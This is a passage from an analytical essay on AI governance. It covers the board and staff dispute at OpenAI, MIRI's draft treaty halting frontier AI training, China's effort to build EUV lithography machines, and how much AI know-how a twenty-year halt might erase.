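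Cohen was writing about pay and equality among fellow citizens, but his reply applies fairly well to control of an AI company. When a team tells a board "you should leave us in charge, because otherwise we will go," it treats its own decision as a fact about the world that the board has to work around. The team still has to explain why it would refuse to work under someone else.

Staff who threaten to leave can sometimes justify it openly. OpenAI's staff wrote that the directors lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees." If that was true, they had a reason for refusing that they could state to anyone, unlike Cohen's kidnapper. An engineer who will not help a reckless owner has an even better reason. Cohen's reply therefore defeats a threat to leave with no such reason behind it, but not an objection to the new controllers. That objection has to be judged on its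 merits, and the number of signatures is little help because staff would also sign for money or friendship.

Cohen also did not think that talented people should be forced to work, and OpenAI's staff were free to resign for any reason. That freedom did not give them a right to choose who would run the company after they left. But Cohen's reply does not imply that a board should risk the team's departure by refusing its demand, just as the parents in his example should probably pay the kidnapper. Sutskever described his vote to bring Altman back as "a Hail Mary" to save the company, and it may have been the best choice available even if the staff had no right to demand it.

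### The danger of a bad handover

Incumbents have a better defense, which does not rely on a threat. A new team could do serious harm with a dangerous system because it does not yet understand the system. It may also be unaware of what it is missing, as the weapons laboratories were during their first testing moratorium. At an AI company, a new team might remove a safeguard that looks redundant or dismiss a warning that its predecessors had learned to take seriously. If millions of people use the service, the damage could spread before anyone traced the cause.

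This is a good reason to hand over slowly, with the old and new teams working together for some time, but a much weaker reason never to hand over. It also applies more to running an existing model than to building the next one, because a new team that does not feel ready can wait before it trains anything. The incumbents are best placed to say how risky a handover would be, but, like the weapons designers, they also have the most to gain by exaggerating the risk.

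OpenAI's board had prepared for almost none of this. It gave Murati less than a day's notice and replaced her two days later. Even if the directors were right about Altman, a mass departure that week would have left a handful of people in charge of a service that had reached 100 million users. But the directors could not easily have prepared openly. Sutskever testified that he had kept his memo from Altman because he feared that if Altman learned of the board's discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear." A board that needs surprise to remove a leader cannot spend the preceding months training that leader's replacements. It has to require the records and deputies routinely, while it is still on good terms with the people it may later need to replace.

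## A halt to frontier AI: what would be forgotten

Some critics of AI want every company and country to stop developing frontier models. The people who train these models would then have to do other work, perhaps for decades, and their unwritten know-how might decay, as the weapons designers feared theirs would after 1992.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has drafted a treaty for such a halt. It wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, because it thinks that building one with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the text. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, gives the same numbers and describes how the United States and China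 might work up to the agreement, starting with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

### What the draft would stop

The two countries would lead a coalition and supply most of the inspectors. The draft measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, and measures computers against the H100, a common Nvidia AI chip.

| Activity | Rule |
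|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | Free |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only listed techniques |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in a monitored facility, within 120 days |

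The ban would cover models much smaller than today's best. Training DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by 2025 about 30 models had taken more than 10²⁵. Scher and colleagues chose the limit on chips so that nobody could train a large model on unmonitored hardware in a reasonable time. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can realistically perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² operations in a week, 10²⁴ in two years and 10²⁵ in twenty.

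The draft also restricts research on methods that would make general models much more capable or much cheaper to train, on ways of spreading training over many small sites, and on better AI chips. Member states could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. The ban on teaching matters most for tacit knowledge, because it would stop experienced people from training successors.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 researchers, and that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. They cite David Luan, who headed an Amazon AI laboratory and said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget. This is one manager's guess, but if it is roughly right, governments could keep track of most of the critical people. Inspectors could interview them, monitor where they work, and place auditors in risky organizations. The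 draft cites the science center that gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work as a model for keeping researchers employed.

None of this would uninvent the technology, and MIRI does not claim that it would. The draft would let people keep running existing models and continue a good deal of training. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, by a common rule of thumb, so SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens, took about 2 × 10²³ operations, a fifth of the limit. Engineers could still do a run like that with the inspectors' approval, and would still learn from mistakes like the repeated random seed.

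### The machine China is trying to copy

In MacKenzie and Spinardi's scheme for uninvention, controlling materials supports the loss of skill. For AI, chips are the material that governments could most easily control. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, knows how to build.

These machines print circuits with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes how they work. Lasers hit molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning it into a 200,000-degree Celsius plasma that gives off the light. Mirrors, which take the German company Zeiss months to make, then focus the light. A machine weighs 180 tons and costs around $250 million. ASML had a prototype in 2001, but the technology didn't produce commercial chips until 2019.

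ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has said that building an EUV lithography machine is only part of the problem. According to 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远！ASML CEO富凯：还要追赶10至15年* (2026), he listed the optics, the light source, precise control and the ability to run stably for a long time. People can learn some of this from a drawing or by taking a machine apart. They probably learn how to keep one running stably mainly by operating machines for years and tracing each fault.

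ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China, but in early 2025 a secret project in Shenzhen finished a prototype. Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that former ASML engineers had built it, some under false names, and that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. The team failed to match ASML's compact design and made its machine many times larger to get more power. The prototype produced EUV light but no working chips. The government wanted chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

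The project also tries to record skill. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them while a camera films each desk, and they earn a bonus when they succeed. This is an unusually thorough attempt to learn from specimens, but the films can only show how to assemble a component, not how to make one.

The biggest difficulty was the optics. ASML buys them from Zeiss, so its former engineers probably knew what the mirrors had to do but not how to make them. A country that wanted all the know-how would have to recruit from the suppliers as well. Export controls are another explanation for the delay besides missing skill, since they kept the team from buying parts. Reuters' account of the project rests largely on anonymous sources, who may have overstated how much the recruits mattered.

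Some of the work is closer to reinvention than to copying. Asia Times reports that two Chinese teams, one led by former ASML engineer Lin Nan, heat the tin with solid-state lasers instead of the carbon dioxide lasers ASML uses. The Chinese teams also know that the technology can work. Jeff Koch, an analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that because commercial EUV exists, "they aren't starting from zero."

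*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that the prototype had still produced no chips by August 2026. In October a Shanghai company, Langdao Silex, showed a light source that it said used 90 percent Chinese components. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that it ran at 15 watts and was three to five years from mass production. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. Fouquet puts China 10 to 15 years behind in advanced chips, and *EUV-Lithografie-Technologie* (2026) quotes a senior Zeiss manager who puts the gap at about 15 years.

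Both executives sell the technology that China is trying to replace, and Fouquet also wants permission to keep selling China older machines. Chinese companies have the opposite incentive, to exaggerate their progress and attract funding. Forecasts have also been unreliable for the older deep-ultraviolet machines. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project expected China to make advanced versions of these on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s. A month later, ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) relayed a report that a state-backed company had begun mass production and would deliver its first machines that year. The forecast could still be right about scale, because James puts Chinese output at about five lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

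American officials also worry that China has a complete EUV machine to study. In June, the Commerce Department told ASML it suspected one had reached the country (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, 2026). ASML called this impossible (TechSpot, *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*, 2026). The company's list showed 314 machines in operation and 26 retired, none of them in mainland China (凤凰网, *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆*, 2026).

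### Designing a chip without the people who know why

Designing an AI chip also depends on unwritten knowledge. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), of Meta, New York University and Stanford, give examples in *Academia x Industry*: why a design may break a timing rule in one place, how to work around power problems in a particular manufacturing process, and when a compromise is acceptable. When an engineer left, colleagues used to keep fragments of this knowledge because they had reviewed designs and hunted for bugs together.

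Lee and colleagues fear that AI agents will make such losses total. If nobody recorded knowledge in a form that an agent can read, they argue, no improvement in the models will bring it back. This goes too far as a general rule, since the coding agent in Jiang and colleagues' study recovered unwritten conventions by testing its work against the original software. But it may be nearly true of chips. A chip project can take years, mistakes are very expensive to fix, and companies keep most designs confidential, so a model has fewer examples to learn from. Lee and colleagues argue from experience, though, and do not measure how much knowledge companies lose.

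MIRI's draft would let chip factories keep operating under monitoring, although the coalition could limit their output. It would stop research on more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them. After twenty years the industry would still know how to copy its old chips, but few people would have experience designing better ones. Weapons laboratories were in a similar position after testing stopped, except that chipmakers could still check whether their products work.

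Scrapping the chips and factories would do much more. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. This is plausible, since ASML took eighteen years to get from a prototype to commercial chips, and China has had difficulty copying the result. Scher and colleagues rejected scrapping the hardware because they thought governments could monitor chips well enough to keep the benefits of having them.

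### After twenty years

The table gives a rough judgment, based on the earlier cases, of what would remain if the halt lasted twenty years.

| Know-how | Likely state after twenty years | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and public code | Almost intact | Many people have copies, though old code may need old software |
| Downloaded weights | Intact | Anyone can copy the files |
| Feasibility knowledge | Intact | Hundreds of millions of people have used the models |
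| Company secrets | Intact if someone kept the files | They are already explicit |
| Small and medium training runs | Mostly intact | The draft allows them |
| Very large training runs | Badly decayed | Nobody could practice, and some faults appear only at full size |
| Habits of large teams | Mostly gone | The teams would have broken up |
| Chip production | Intact if factories stayed open | Workers would keep training each other |

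Twenty years is shorter than the two generations MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind. A researcher who was 30 when the halt began would be 50 at the end and could still teach, although much of what she remembered would concern old software and chips. The know-how for Fogbank disappeared in less time, but only after production had stopped completely. Many AI researchers would probably move into work the draft encourages, such as medical models and self-driving cars, and would keep using some of the same skills.

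The skill most likely to disappear is the ability of several hundred people to prepare and rescue a very large training run together. Meta's recruits, who were still in practice, needed about ten months, so a team assembled after a twenty-year halt would probably need longer, perhaps several years. The team could regain the ability by starting with permitted runs and enlarging them step by step, so the halt would cause a real delay but not a permanent loss.

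### A specimen that can be copied

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that surviving specimens cannot replace tacit knowledge. A warhead in a museum helps people make another only if they take it apart to work out how it was built. Copying a saved model's file, by contrast, produces another working model at almost no cost. Today's models could therefore be uninvented, in the strict sense, only if every copy of their weights or every computer able to run them disappeared. A halt could only make people lose the ability to build better models.

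People have already downloaded the weights of many AI models. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could not stop people from using these models, so their proposal limits only how much further the models may be trained. Since the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best public closed one, a halt that began now would leave a nearly current model on private computers around the world.

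The chip limit would not necessarily stop people from running such a model. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so it would fit on a cluster too small for compulsory monitoring. Chips wear out, usually after a few years, but people could buy replacements under the draft.

A saved model could also explain old code to a newcomer after the people who wrote it had forgotten how it worked. It might do some of the research itself, as AI agents already do at the leading companies.

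This last possibility weakens the draft, which mainly covers training and does much less to control how people use finished models. Scher and colleagues wrote that as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance AI research substantially. They warned that once models could automate much of that research, governments would also have to control their use, through more invasive measures. By August 2026, on Anthropic's own figures, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research and development work. That is close enough to full automation to make the original assumption doubtful, but the 2026 summary kept the same thresholds.

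### Who would have to stop wanting it

South Africa gave up its bombs when its government no longer wanted them. For frontier AI, many more people would have to change their minds, starting with the American and Chinese governments, including their armed forces and intelligence agencies. So would AI companies and their investors, chipmakers and their suppliers, researchers with careers in the field, and customers who expect next year's model to be better. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They hope leaders would change their minds if they came to believe there is even a 10 percent chance of human extinction.

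The draft relies partly on rewards. Countries that joined could buy and use AI chips under supervision, while others would find it very hard to get them. Countries that tried to build superintelligence could face sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attack. These measures might stop people from trying to build the technology without removing their desire for it.

The draft asks people only to postpone superintelligence. Governments could lift the halt once researchers had a record of solving problems in alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. People who expect the work to resume have a reason to keep their notes and stay in touch with former colleagues. That may be sensible policy, since someone will need the skill if the halt ends, but it makes the skill less likely to be forgotten.

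Restricting materials can also strengthen the desire for them. The United States began pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales to China in 2018, and China began a drive to recruit foreign-trained chip experts the next year. The pressure may not have caused the drive, because China already wanted its own chip industry. Fouquet has warned that shutting a country out completely would make it redouble its own research. His company profits from sales to China, but the Shenzhen project is some evidence that he is right.

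### What could buy time

A halt could work even if nobody forgot anything, as long as governments could detect a violation before it succeeded. Chips make this much easier than it was with small centrifuge plants. Scher and colleagues think a data center with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. A violator with 16 H100s would need twenty years for a run of 10²⁵ operations at present speeds. To make its own advanced chips, it would have to do what China has not yet managed, even with state funding, thousands of engineers and former ASML staff.

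Loss of skill would add to that delay. A secret project would need some of the few people with experience of very large training runs, and their disappearance from their usual jobs might attract attention. After a halt of many years, the project would have to retrain them or rediscover what they had known. The delay would be longest if governments also scrapped the chip factories, because both the machines and the people who understood them would be gone.

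The case is weaker for a member state that left. Under the draft, it must give twelve months' notice, during which the coalition could try to remove its ability to build superintelligence. But if it refused to cooperate and still had its data centers, it could start training almost at once. Lost skill would then be the main obstacle, and might delay it by a year or a few years rather than decades.

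### How cheaper training could undo it

All these calculations assume that training a capable model will keep taking as much computing power as it does now. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 study which estimated that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability had fallen threefold each year. If the number falls by a factor of *r* each year, a model that takes *C* operations today will take only *L* after

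*t* = ln(*C*/*L*)/ln *r*

years. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ operations today. The table shows how long it would take to fall to the draft's two main thresholds.

| Yearly fall in operations needed | Years until it takes 10²⁴ | Years until it takes 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 4 | 8 |
| 1.5-fold | 11 | 23 |
| 1.2-fold | 25 | 51 |

At the historical threefold rate, people could train the model without telling anyone after about eight years, well within a twenty-year halt. This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. The ban would probably slow progress a lot, because the historical rate comes from a period when thousands of people worked openly on the problem with ever more computing power. If the ban cut the rate to 1.2-fold, the thresholds would hold for the full twenty years.

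But research bans are harder to enforce than limits on chips. Scher and colleagues accept that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on alternative approaches unnoticed. A single discovery can also equal several years of average progress. The transformer alone brought a 7.2-fold saving, about two years' worth, according to the same 2024 study. Copies of today's models, running on clusters too small to monitor, could help search for such discoveries, so losing human researchers might slow the search less than the draft assumes.

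The coalition could lower its thresholds, and the head of its technical body could do so for thirty days without waiting for approval. But at the historical rate, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall by a factor of three each year to give the same protection, reaching about a fifth of one H100 after four years. MIRI puts most consumer computers at between a third and a tenth of an H100, so inspectors would by then have to monitor ordinary people's machines. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong.
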